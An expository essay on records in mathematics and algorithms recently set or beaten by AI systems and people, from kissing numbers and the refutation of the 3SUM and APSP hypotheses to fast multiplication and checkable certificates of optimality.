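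Other agents refined the new arrangement, and one of them found a better way to measure its errors and cut them to around $10^{-50}$. By then most of the inner products between the sphere centres (numbers that encode the angles between them) were very close to whole numbers, and rounding them gave an arrangement that was provably valid. The same method worked for up to 600 spheres. An agent then noticed that all the arrangements from 594 to 600 shared a core of 496 vectors, and looked for ways to extend it with a wider class of coordinates, which produced the arrangement of 604 spheres.

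The agents used AlphaEvolve's scoring method, but Bianchi and colleagues traced the new construction back through the agents' own submissions, so it looks more like a new idea than a refinement of AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres. Cohn and Li (2024), in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions*, keep a table of current bounds, which now lists the kissing number in eleven dimensions as between 604 and 868. Ganzhinov's record was 276 spheres below the upper bound; AlphaEvolve added one sphere and the later agents added eleven.

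In higher dimensions, other computer-assisted work has been beating AI records even faster. On 25 September, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) announced new lower bounds on the kissing number in 19 different dimensions in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*. A team of AI agents called Qiushi Engine found the bounds, which rose by one sphere in two of those dimensions and by 7,552 in dimension 39. In November, *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) reported better bounds in all thirteen of those dimensions, including seven that Yang and colleagues had improved in September.

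Both sets of results build on the same 48-dimensional lattice, in which a sphere touches 52,416,000 others. The November results came from a more thorough search for ways to combine pieces of that lattice, so they were closer to a refinement than to a new idea. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32-35 and 37-39* (2026), for which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran most of the searches, covers seven more of the dimensions on the September list. Its results in dimensions 38 and 39 build directly on arrangements that other researchers had published.

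### Polishing an AI's answer

Most of the other new records on EinsteinArena improved only slightly on the old ones. For the Tammes problem, where the goal is to place 50 points on a sphere as far apart as possible, the score rose from 0.5134719 to 0.5134721. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, the records of successive AI systems differ only in the sixth decimal place.

One example of this kind of refinement is the second autocorrelation inequality, which concerns how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. A search represents the function as a row of steps. AlphaEvolve's best score was 0.9610, from a function with 50,000 steps. Agents doubled the number of steps and refined the result to 0.9622, then reached 0.9626 with 400,000 steps. Part of this gain came from enlarging the set of possible answers, since using more steps allows functions that fewer steps can't represent.

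A small model can sometimes improve on a much larger model's solution. In *ThetaEvolve* (2025), a model with 8 billion parameters started from AlphaEvolve's best solution to the first autocorrelation inequality and improved it slightly, mostly by making small changes to the steps.

### Random sampling and the shared search space

It isn't obvious how much AlphaEvolve's complexity contributes to its results. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Random sampling used a model to generate many independent programs and kept the best one. Sequential sampling also showed the model earlier programs that had run successfully, chosen at random regardless of score. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per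 problem.

Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on two. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six and AlphaEvolve on four. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem because of the cost, so individual comparisons could easily have come out differently.

The table shows six of the problems and, for each, the best value from later work that Gideoni and colleagues, Zheng, or Bianchi and colleagues report. Lower values are better for the distance ratio and the uncertainty inequality.

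| Problem | AlphaEvolve, first record | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling | Later best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums and differences | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.173077 |
| 26 circles | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.635983 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 | 604 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.9626 |
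| Distance ratio, 16 points | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Uncertainty inequality | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3482 |

Cheap sampling did not work at all on the kissing number problem. On the sums and differences problem, all three $20 searches finished below 1.14465, the value people had reached in 2007, and well below the value Gerbicz's formula produced in one second.

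The last row is for the uncertainty inequality, which concerns a function and its Fourier transform. All four methods stopped at 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to make it easier to optimise and to allow a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. The four methods had first stopped at the limit of a formulation that people had chosen, so their agreement on 0.3521 did not show that it was the optimum.

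Hints from people matter too. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes expert advice, such as placing larger circles near the centre. It found its best packing in all three runs with that prompt, and in one of three runs with a prompt that gave almost no such advice.

### AI records that have stood

Plenty of AI-found records have survived attempts to beat them. Of the 15 problems on EinsteinArena in May 2026, AlphaEvolve was the source of the earlier record on 13. Agents had beaten nine of those and failed to beat four. The survivors were:

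- the packing of 26 circles;
- a difference basis, which is a small set of numbers whose differences cover a long range;
- a Heilbronn problem, which asks for 11 points in a triangle with no three of them forming a very small triangle;
- the Thomson problem for 282 electric charges on a sphere.

Nine out of 13 is not a good estimate of how often AI records are beaten, because the organisers deliberately included some problems for which they knew of much better human solutions, such as one connected with the prime number theorem. The other four records were still unbeaten after about two months on one website, which isn't strong evidence that they are optimal.

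AlphaEvolve's lower bound for the Katz–Tao exponent, another constant that relates sums to differences, has lasted longer. In 2025 AlphaEvolve raised the bound, about 1.779, in the eighth decimal place, and *A New Record for the Katz-Tao Sum-Difference Exponent* (November 2026) still lists the result as the best lower bound. Since then, proofs have reduced the upper bound from 11/6, or about 1.8333, to 1.8263. AlphaEvolve's example may be very close to optimal, but the gap between the bounds is still more than a million times larger than the improvement it made.

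Davis rightly noted that there may have been nothing better to find in some of the problems where AlphaEvolve only matched the known answer. Georgiev and colleagues say its solutions to small cases were often optimal. On the kissing problem, it matched the known record in most of the dimensions they tried. In dimensions one to four and in dimension eight, that record is the proved maximum.

The best known lower bound for the kissing number in twelve dimensions was 840. *GigaEvo* tried to beat it and found no improvement. A search in eight dimensions would also find no improvement on 240, which is optimal. But 840 was not optimal, since Cohn and Li's table now gives 841, from a construction by Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun.

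## Algorithm bounds from October 2026 that fell within days

The fastest known running time for a problem is an upper bound on the time required to solve it. In October 2026, AI systems beat several running times that experts had long believed to be optimal. Within days, people, many of them working with AI, had beaten some of the new records.

Theorists compare running times by how they grow with the size of the input, $n$. If an algorithm takes time $n^2$, doubling the size of the input quadruples the running time. Theorists ignore constant factors, so these records are about very large inputs and may make no difference to any computation that people run.

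### Hypotheses drawn from failed searches

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, moves two pointers inward from the ends of the list to find a pair that cancels it. This takes $n$ passes of about $n$ steps each, or about $n^2$ steps in total. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network. The textbook method takes each point in turn as a possible stopover and checks whether it shortens any of the $n^2$ routes, which takes about $n^3$ steps in total.

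Decades of work on 3SUM and APSP produced only small savings. Chan, in *More Logarithmic-factor Speedups for 3SUM, (median,+)-convolution, and Some Geometric 3SUM-hard Problems*, reduced the running time for 3SUM to roughly $n^2/(\log n)^2$. The best APSP algorithm also saved a factor that grows more slowly than any power of $n$. Nobody could lower the exponent below 2 for 3SUM or below 3 for APSP.

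After these failures, researchers in fine-grained complexity, the study of exact exponents like these, hypothesized that the exponents could not be lowered. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm solves 3SUM in time $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, and the APSP hypothesis was that none solves APSP in time $n^{3-\varepsilon}$. *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, a 2026 conference paper by Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, still described the 3SUM hypothesis as central to the field.

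Each hypothesis was a claim of absolute optimality, apart from small factors, and was supported by failed searches for faster algorithms rather than by proof. This evidence was stronger because researchers had connected many problems by reductions, which turn a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another. For example, a much faster algorithm for comparing two trees, which biologists use to compare RNA structures, would also have given a much faster algorithm for APSP. So people working on many different problems had been testing the same hypothesis, often unintentionally, and none had found an algorithm fast enough to refute it.

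There were also proofs about restricted kinds of algorithm. For instance, an algorithm that only adds distances and takes minimums, in a fixed sequence, needs about $n^3$ steps to solve APSP. Those proofs are correct, but they don't cover algorithms that do anything else.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found an algorithm that Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified, strengthened and presented on 5 October in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. It solves 3SUM in time $n^{1.9992}$ and APSP in time $n^{2.9995}$, which refutes the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. Claude also verified the main results in Lean.

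The main ingredients had been in print since 1981 and 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches, starting from other algebraic identities, without success. The many failures were less independent than they looked, because most people thought that fast matrix multiplication helped only when a problem needed nearly all of the outputs. The hard cases of these problems need only a small share.

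Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the refutation, with some justification, a success for fine-grained complexity. Researchers had used reductions to extend the presumed hardness from one problem to another, and those reductions now spread the speed-up. A theorem of the form "if 3SUM needs time $n^2$, so does this problem" is still true, although its premise is false.

### Computing only the wanted entries

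Existing reductions turn both problems into finding which edges of a network lie in a triangle. That problem can be restated in terms of sets. There are $N$ sets on the left and $N$ on the right, all drawn from the same $D$ items, where $D$ is much smaller than $N$. For each pair in a given list, the task is to count the items the two sets share.

The left sets form the rows of a matrix $X$ and the right sets form the columns of a matrix $Y$, with a 1 for each item in a set and a 0 for each item outside it. The entry of $XY$ in row $I$ and column $J$ is then the number of items that left set $I$ shares with right set $J$. The product is called thin because the side that $X$ and $Y$ share, which has length $D$, is so short.

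Suppose the list contains $N^2/\sqrt{D}$ pairs. There are two obvious ways to get those entries:

- Computing them one at a time takes $D$ multiplications each, or $N^2\sqrt{D}$ altogether.
- Computing the whole product takes at least $N^2$ steps, because it has $N^2$ entries.

Claude's algorithm takes about $N^2/D^{0.063}$ steps, fewer than writing down the whole product would take. This bound requires $N$ to be at least $D^{18}$. With 10,000 items, that means at least $10^{72}$ sets on each side, and the saving is a factor of about 1.8, ignoring constant factors.

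The easiest version of the trick to follow is in Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*. Suppose $D = 2$, so that each entry of the product has the form $a_1b_1 + a_2b_2$. Set $a_3 = 0$ and $b_3 = -(b_1 + b_2)$. Then for any numbers $u_1, u_2, v_1, v_2, v_3$,

$$a_1b_1+a_2b_2=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big[(u_1+a_j)(v_j+b_j)+(u_2-a_j)\,v_j\big]-(u_1+u_2)(v_1+v_2+v_3).$$

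Computing a single entry this way takes seven multiplications instead of two. But the $u$'s and $v$'s can be anything, and Karingula and Lovett choose them so that each of the six products inside the sum can be used for $k$ different entries. The number of shared products per entry is then $6/k$, which is small when $k$ is large. Only the product after the minus sign is used for just one entry, and the algorithm skips it if that entry isn't needed.

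For larger $D$, the algorithm applies the same rule to blocks of the matrices, halving $D$ at each step, and follows only the calculations that lead to wanted entries. The proof requires $k$ to be at least 81. When $k$ is 81, one step of the rule covers about $10^{64}$ entries.

### Lower exponents for 3SUM

Alman and Vassilevska Williams's October paper gives randomized algorithms for real-number inputs that solve 3SUM in expected time $n^{1.998}$ and APSP in $n^{2.998}$. It leaves out slightly better but more complicated versions. For APSP, a footnote sketches another route that would have roughly tripled the reduction in the exponent. A published record can therefore be worse than the best output its publishers have, because they also care about readability.

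Majdoddin (2026), in *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172*, used Claude models to improve both halves of the method. When $D = N^{1/18}$, saving a factor of $D^{0.063}$ equals saving $N^{0.0035}$, but the original reduction from 3SUM kept only a quarter of that saving. Majdoddin found reductions that keep all of it. He also replaced the ten-term identity behind the matrix algorithm with a five-term one, from an older algorithm that Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention but don't use. This raised the saving to $N^{0.0055}$.

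A larger improvement had already appeared on Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks records for algorithm running times. On 11 October it listed a Lean-verified algorithm for 3SUM with an exponent of 1.962, which was still the best in its table the next day.

| 3SUM algorithm | Exponent | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 2 | 0 |
| First published version of Claude's algorithm | 1.9992 | 0.0008 |
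| With Majdoddin's matrix step only | 1.99863 | 0.00137 |
| With Majdoddin's reductions only | 1.99650 | 0.0035 |
| With both | 1.99450 | 0.0055 |
| Lean-verified entry of 11 October | 1.962 | 0.038 |

For a list of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, lowering the exponent by 0.0008 cuts the running time by about 1%, and lowering it by 0.038 cuts it by about 41%. The true exponent could be much lower than the current bounds, but not below 1, because any algorithm has to read the list.

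Majdoddin ruled out many possible replacements for his five-term identity, and it was the best for this method among those he examined. But he writes that it "is not shown to be optimal", since some kinds of identity remain unexamined.

### Simplicity as another score

Karingula and Lovett's algorithm has worse exponents than the original, but they didn't try to optimize them. They wanted a simpler proof and used a large group of AI agents to look for one. Judged by simplicity, their result is better. In *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) count about 18 pages for the original explanation of the matrix algorithm and 7 for Karingula and Lovett's.

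On 17 November Chan and colleagues went further, with a complete 3SUM algorithm that takes about five pages and uses no matrix multiplication. It treats a number as the set of positions where its binary form has a 1. For example, 5 is 101 and 2 is 010. Their sets don't overlap, so combining them gives 111, which is 7, the sum of the two numbers. But 5 and 1 are 101 and 001, which share a position, so adding them involves a carry. The algorithm therefore shrinks and scrambles the numbers at random, enough times that a pair that matters is likely to come out without overlaps at least once. It then combines the sets with a standard method, restricted to the wanted outputs.

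That cut-down method was published in 2010. Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite it in a remark but didn't pursue it as a way to solve 3SUM. The algorithm behind the 1.962 record also seems to combine sets this way, though Chan and colleagues could find no human-written explanation of it. So the largest improvement in the exponent and the shortest explanation probably both came from abandoning the first algorithm's approach.

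The $k$-SUM problem is to find $k$ numbers that add up to zero among $n$ given numbers. The old approach had left open another hypothesis, that this takes time of about $n^{(k+1)/2}$ when $k$ is odd. Chan and colleagues used the new approach to refute it for every odd $k$, with randomized algorithms for whole-number inputs. They remark that understanding and better exposition may now matter more than small improvements in the exponent.

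Simpler results also followed the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of $n$ variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each on at most three variables. Trying every choice takes about $2^n$ steps. Faster methods replace the 2 with a smaller number, but under the hypothesis the number of steps must still grow at least as fast as $c^n$ for some $c$ above 1. On 26 October OpenAI released an AI-found algorithm, with a Lean proof, that takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than $n$.

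Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). An internal Claude model had found its core on 16 October with no human input. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's release.

Disproving the Exponential Time Hypothesis also disproved the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies it. The strong hypothesis concerns a more general version of the problem, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed three weeks earlier as one that their method did not speed up. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed one of these two hypotheses and no longer have that support.

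### Multiplying large integers

Mathematicians have been wrong before about which multiplication method is fastest. Murtagh (2026) reports in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* that for millennia they believed nothing could beat the schoolbook method, which takes about $n^2$ steps for two $n$-digit numbers. In 1960 a 23-year-old student found a faster one. By 2021 the record was $n \log n$, which most experts thought was the best possible.

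On 6 October OpenAI released results on several hundred open problems, including an algorithm that multiplies $n$-bit numbers in time

$$n(\log n)^{1-\kappa}$$

for a tiny positive number $\kappa$, about $2^{-182}$ or $1.6 \times 10^{-55}$. David Harvey, one of the two mathematicians behind the 2021 record, had thought that any such saving was impossible. In Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, he calls the improvement enormous all the same. His reason is that a power of $\log n$, however small, eventually outgrows the factors that earlier records had saved, such as the one in 2007, which was smaller than $\log\log n$.

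The algorithm builds on the standard fast method, which splits each number into digits and applies a Fourier transform, a calculation that lets a computer multiply the digits point by point. Vitalik Buterin's *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth.limo, 2026) explains that the new algorithm arranges the digits in a grid with many dimensions and works along all of them at once. Most of the work then consists of huge batches of a simpler calculation, the Walsh transform, and the algorithm does each batch with slightly less work than doing the transforms separately.

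OpenAI's $\kappa$ was so small that people and AI agents began submitting larger values to a public GitHub repository. By 12 October, six days after the release, Big O Speedrun listed a value of about 0.0016, roughly $10^{52}$ times OpenAI's. On 22 October, *Conditional κ = 0.00300105 (+4.105e-5 over #4440)*, by the contributor 1337isnot1337, raised it to about 0.0030, the latest value on record.

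All these values depend on the general framework in OpenAI's paper being correct. On 20 October Harvey thought the result plausible, but he hadn't checked most of the details and knew of no Lean proof. Some caution about the wider release is reasonable. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and that within four days of the release OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

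In one construction within the framework, using fewer wires to carry intermediate values allows a larger $\kappa$. Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı (2026), in *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors*, removed 377,890 of about 177 million wires, which raised $\kappa$ for that construction from $4.124 \times 10^{-5}$ to $4.131 \times 10^{-5}$. They checked the conditions in exact arithmetic and showed that, to 14 decimal places, this is the largest $\kappa$ their method can certify for that set of wires. Other constructions had already given a value nearly 40 times as large.

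The search also shows that a slowdown can be misleading. In one part of the construction, each round removed a few groups of wires, called roles. The first ten rounds removed 8, 8, 8, 6, 6, 6, 4, 4, 2 and 2 roles, which looked like a search running out of improvements. The next four removed 5, 8, 9 and 12, because a change in round 11 allowed a family of further savings that the search couldn't reach before.

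Harvey proposes the name "exponent of integer multiplication" for the lowest power of $\log n$ that algorithms can reach or get arbitrarily close to. If the framework is correct, the repository's record shows that this exponent is at most about 0.997. The obvious lower bound is 0, since a computer has to read all $n$ bits. For numbers with a billion bits, $\log n$ is about 30, so the best known saving would reduce the running time by about 1%. Buterin classes the algorithm as "galactic", meaning that its constant factors are too large for it to save time on any practical input.

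### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform converts $n$ samples of a signal into the strengths of $n$ frequencies, and phones and MRI scanners depend on it. The usual algorithm, the fast Fourier transform of 1965, takes about $n \log n$ operations. OpenAI's October release reduced the exponent of $\log n$ by $10^{-13}$. Big O Speedrun then listed a reduction of 0.000747 on 9 October and a Lean-verified reduction of 0.00102 on 11 October.

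On 24 November OpenAI released a much stronger result. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that it gives the minimum number of operations as

$$n\sqrt{\log n},$$

apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of $\log n$. The result applies to linear circuits, the standard model for this problem, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two values already computed. It comes with a Lean proof, which one outsider has rebuilt and rechecked.

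The saving in the power of $\log n$ is therefore 0.5, the most any algorithm can achieve in this model. The October record saved 0.00102, about 0.2% of that maximum. The exact value of the matrix multiplication exponent has since been proved too, replacing a record bound.

### Gaps between primes

Records set by people can also fall quickly. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. Mathematicians work towards it by proving that infinitely many pairs differ by at most some fixed larger number. Yitang Zhang proved the first such bound, 70 million, in 2013, and within about a year a large collaboration had reduced it to 246.

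After that, progress by people almost stopped. By September 2026 their record was 240. Then different AI laboratories reduced it to 212 and 186 within days. Progress had paused near 240 because of the methods people were using, even though a better bound could be proved. Two primes above 2 always differ by an even number, so the bound can't go below 2, and the next record could be any even number from 2 to 184.

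## What proves that no better output exists

A certificate of optimality is a checkable proof that no valid output scores better than a stated value. If a verified output has exactly that score, it is optimal. The short argument that no bound on prime gaps can go below 2 is a proof of this kind, and it covers every method, including those nobody has tried.

### A ring of five points

Five points, numbered in order, form a ring. The task is to choose as many points as possible with no two adjacent. Points 1 and 3 are a valid choice, so the maximum is at least 2.

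Let $x_i$ equal 1 if the choice includes point $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Each edge of the ring allows at most one of its two ends:

$$x_1+x_2\le 1,\quad x_2+x_3\le 1,\quad x_3+x_4\le 1,\quad x_4+x_5\le 1,\quad x_5+x_1\le 1.$$

Every point is an end of two edges, so adding the five constraints counts every point twice:

$$2(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5)\le 5.$$

The total is therefore at most 2.5. It is also a whole number, so it is at most 2, and points 1 and 3 are an optimal choice.

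The checker only has to add five inequalities and round down. In a ring of 101 points, the same argument takes 101 inequalities and gives a maximum of 50, which can be reached by choosing every second point. An exhaustive search would have to check about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ subsets. The two-world argument doesn't apply to either ring, because a world with a better choice would have to break one of the constraints.

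### Duality

Adding up constraints to limit a score is a simple case of duality. Suppose the score is $c \cdot x$, and every valid $x$ is non-negative and satisfies the constraints $Ax \le b$. Give each constraint a non-negative weight, and let $y$ be the list of weights. If the weighted constraints count every part of $x$ at least as heavily as the score does, which means $A^{\mathsf T}y \ge c$, then

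$$c\cdot x \;\le\; y\cdot Ax \;\le\; y\cdot b.$$

In the ring, every weight is ½ and $y \cdot b$ is 2.5. Any weights that meet the condition give a correct bound, so it doesn't matter how anyone found them. Badly chosen ones only make the bound looser.

Sometimes the constraints are too weak for any weights to work. If all five points are adjacent to each other, a valid choice can include only one. But setting every $x_i$ to ½ satisfies all ten edge constraints and gives a total of 2.5, so no weighting can prove a limit below 2.5. Rounding down gives a limit of 2, which is still above the true maximum of 1.

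Stronger constraints solve this. For any three of the points, the three edges between them limit the total for those points to 1.5, and therefore to 1, since the total must be a whole number. There are ten such triples and each point is in six of them, so adding the ten limits shows that six times the total for all five points is at most 10. That total is then at most 1.67, which rounds down to 1.

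Allowing values such as ½ is a relaxation, which replaces the valid outputs with a larger set that is easier to handle. The best score in the larger set is at least as good as the true optimum, so it serves as a bound. Each new constraint shrinks the larger set and can tighten the bound, but a constraint that excludes even one valid output may make the bound false.

### The minimum overlap constant

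Often the best known output doesn't reach the best proved bound, so we know only an interval that contains the optimum. One example is a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1955. Split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two sets, $A$ and $B$, of equal size. For each whole number $k$, count the pairs with $a - b = k$, where $a$ is in $A$ and $b$ is in $B$. The aim is to make the largest of these counts as small as possible.

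Splitting the numbers from 1 to 4 into {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives the difference −2 twice. Splitting them into {1, 4} and {2, 3} gives four different differences, so the largest count is 1. For the numbers from 1 to $2n$, split into two sets of equal size, the smallest possible largest count is close to a constant times $n$ when $n$ is large. Nobody knows the exact value of this constant, which is called the minimum overlap constant.

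Low counts are better here, so a construction gives an upper bound. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) explains that the construction can be a function giving the share of numbers near each position that belong to $A$, rather than an actual split of the numbers. AI systems search for such functions.

Counting gives the simplest lower bound. Any split has $n^2$ pairs and fewer than $4n$ possible differences, so some difference occurs more than $n/4$ times. This proves the constant is at least 0.25, the bound Erdős gave in 1955.

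The table shows how the interval has narrowed. It combines the histories in *Erdős minimum overlap constant* and in Davis, Ivanisvili and Tao's *A curated collection of optimization constants* (2026) with the latest lower bound.

| Date | Best proved lower bound | Best construction | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 0.356393 | 0.4 | 0.0436 |
| 2016 | 0.356393 | 0.380927 | 0.0245 |
| 2022 | 0.379005 | 0.380927 | 0.00192 |
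| 2025 | 0.379005 | 0.380924 | 0.00192 |
| June 2026 | 0.37912 | 0.380868 | 0.00175 |

White (2022), in *Erdős' minimum overlap problem*, proved a lower bound that removed 92% of the remaining interval between the lower and upper bounds, although it produced no better construction. He obtained it by relaxing the problem and applying duality. Finer settings reached 0.37905 but not 0.3791, and he concluded that his method probably couldn't go much above 0.379.

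*AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (Kim and Pilanci, 2026) got past that point with new constraints that AI agents found. A share has to lie between 0 and 1 at every position, but White's relaxation didn't use this fact directly. The agents added it as a constraint on averages. When the weights are non-negative, neither the average share belonging to $A$ nor the average share belonging to $B$ can be negative.

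The proof divides the possible functions into boxes according to three of their properties, such as the average difference between members of the two sets. A list of dual weights gives a lower bound for each box, and a program checks the weights in interval arithmetic. If a box's bound is too low, the method splits that box and repeats the process. The smallest bound over all the boxes is 0.37912.

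A proof can account for infinitely many possibilities by grouping them into a finite number of boxes and checking each box. *A Certified Lower Bound for Lebesgue's Universal Cover Problem* (2026) uses this method to prove that any convex shape that can cover every flat figure of diameter 1 has an area of at least 0.833. The best known cover has an area of about 0.8441.

For the minimum overlap constant, the best known construction is within 0.46% of the optimum. Further work could still lower the upper bound or raise the lower bound. All the AI constructions from 2025 and 2026 together lowered the upper bound by 0.000059, while Kim and Pilanci raised the lower bound by about twice that amount.

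### Exhaustive search with a checkable log

A sorting network sorts a list with a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares the values at two fixed positions and swaps them if they are out of order. Sorting three inputs needs three comparators, because two can produce at most four different rearrangements, and each of the six possible input orders needs a different one.

The same counting argument shows that 11 inputs need at least 26 comparators. A stronger structural bound, which David Van Voorhis proved in 1972, concerns the smallest possible number of comparators for $n$ inputs, $s(n)$:

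$$s(n)\ge s(n-1)+\lceil \log_2 n\rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. Ten inputs need 29 comparators, so 11 inputs need at least $29 + 4 = 33$. The best known network for 11 inputs had 35, so a network with 33 or 34 was still possible.

Harder (2020), in *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels*, ruled both out with an exhaustive search. He relied on a classic theorem that a network sorts every list if it sorts every list of zeros and ones, so for 11 inputs there are only 2,048 lists to consider. Each line of his certificate states that some collection of these lists needs at least a certain number of comparators. Four rules justify the lines, including these two:

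- If a collection has more than $n + 1$ lists, it needs at least one comparator, because only $n + 1$ lists of zeros and ones are already sorted.
- If every useful first comparator leaves a collection that needs at least five more, the original collection needs at least six.

Another rule extends Van Voorhis's inequality to collections of lists, which lets the search skip many cases. The final certificate has 12,659,079 steps. Running the search and building the certificate took about three days, while checking it took 34 minutes.

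The minimum for 12 inputs then followed without another search. Van Voorhis's inequality gives at least $35 + 4 = 39$ comparators, and a network with 39 was already known. Both of these old networks were optimal, as was the best known network in every smaller case settled by then. Good records are sometimes optimal, but proving it can take decades. The proof for nine inputs came about 40 years after the proof for eight.

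A report that says only that a search found nothing is much weaker evidence than a log like Harder's, because a bug could have made the program skip a case. Harder wrote his checker in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant like Lean, and proved it correct there. Readers therefore don't have to trust the search program, the program that made the certificate, or the proofs in Harder's paper, though they still have to trust the hardware, the compiler, Isabelle itself and the formal statement of the problem.

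*Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof* (Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp, 2015) describes work on a similar checker for the proof that 24 comparators can't sort nine inputs. The paper lists a network that sorts 13 inputs with 45 comparators. Harder's result raises the lower bound for 13 inputs to 43, so the minimum could be 43, 44 or 45.

### The shortest sorting programs

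AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, learned to write sorting programs one processor instruction at a time. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaDev's programs sorted three numbers in 17 instructions and five in 42, compared with 18 and 46 for the human benchmarks. For four numbers, AlphaDev only matched the benchmark of 28.

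Mankowitz and colleagues also claimed to have proved that no program for sorting three numbers is shorter than 17 instructions. Their brute-force search covered roughly $10^{32}$ programs and took more than three days. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, then published one program with 14 instructions and another with 15. The first saves instructions by repeating some in a loop. The second has no loop or jump, but uses a table in memory to look up where each number belongs.

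So the claim was false as stated, though it may be true for the kinds of instruction the search allowed. A certificate of optimality covers only the outputs that its formal statement defines as valid, so that statement has to specify which instructions are permitted.

*Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) defines exactly which programs are permitted. The numbers start in the processor's registers, and a program may use only copy instructions, comparisons and two kinds of conditional copy. Under these rules, the shortest program that sorts three numbers has 11 instructions. Loading the numbers from memory and storing them again takes another six, for a total of 17, the length of AlphaDev's program.

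Ullrich and Hack proved that sorting four numbers takes at least 20 instructions by exhaustively searching programs of length 19. Four loads and four stores bring the minimum to 28 under these rules, which probably explains why AlphaDev only matched the human benchmark.

Their search builds programs one instruction at a time and tracks what each partial program does to every possible input order, of which there are 24 for four numbers. It safely discards a partial program in three cases:

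- The program has overwritten one of the numbers and can't recover it.
- Too few instructions remain to sort one of the input orders.
- Another program of the same length has the same effect on every order.

Another shortcut from Ullrich and Hack drops programs that seem to be making slow progress. It helps find good programs for longer lists, but it can drop the best one, so a search that uses it doesn't prove a minimum.

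A certificate that an output is best on one score also does little to show that it is best on another. In Neri's tests, a plain program that compiles to 18 instructions ran 6% to 29% faster than AlphaDev's 17-instruction program. For sorting three numbers, Ullrich and Hack could list all the shortest programs and time each one to find the fastest of them.

### Certificates from untrusted AI

An untrusted AI can propose certificates as well as constructions. A sound verifier accepts or rejects a certificate as it would any other candidate output. The AI could withhold a certificate it had found, but it couldn't get a false one accepted.

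Kim and Pilanci's agents, which used Claude Opus 4.6, worked this way. On the first autocorrelation inequality, one agent mistakenly considered only symmetric functions and obtained a lower bound of 1.344. A second agent, assigned to look for invalid steps, pointed out that this bound didn't cover asymmetric functions. After dropping the restriction, the agents proved a bound of 1.2937, still better than the previous 1.28.

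A program checks the numerical part of Kim and Pilanci's final proofs, but they themselves confirmed that the constraints hold for every valid function. A Lean proof could remove this dependence on human review, although someone would still have to check that the theorem describes the intended problem.

AI systems have also proved bounds that hold in infinitely many cases. OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* includes a proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture by an internal model. The conjecture is about convex bodies in $n$ dimensions whose centre of mass is their only interior point with whole-number coordinates. The proof shows that the volume of such a body is at most

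$$\frac{(n+1)^n}{n!}.$$

In two dimensions the bound is an area of 4.5. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3) has exactly that area, and its only interior point with whole-number coordinates is its centre of mass, (1, 1). So the triangle is optimal. The bound is sharp in every dimension, so it cannot be lowered.

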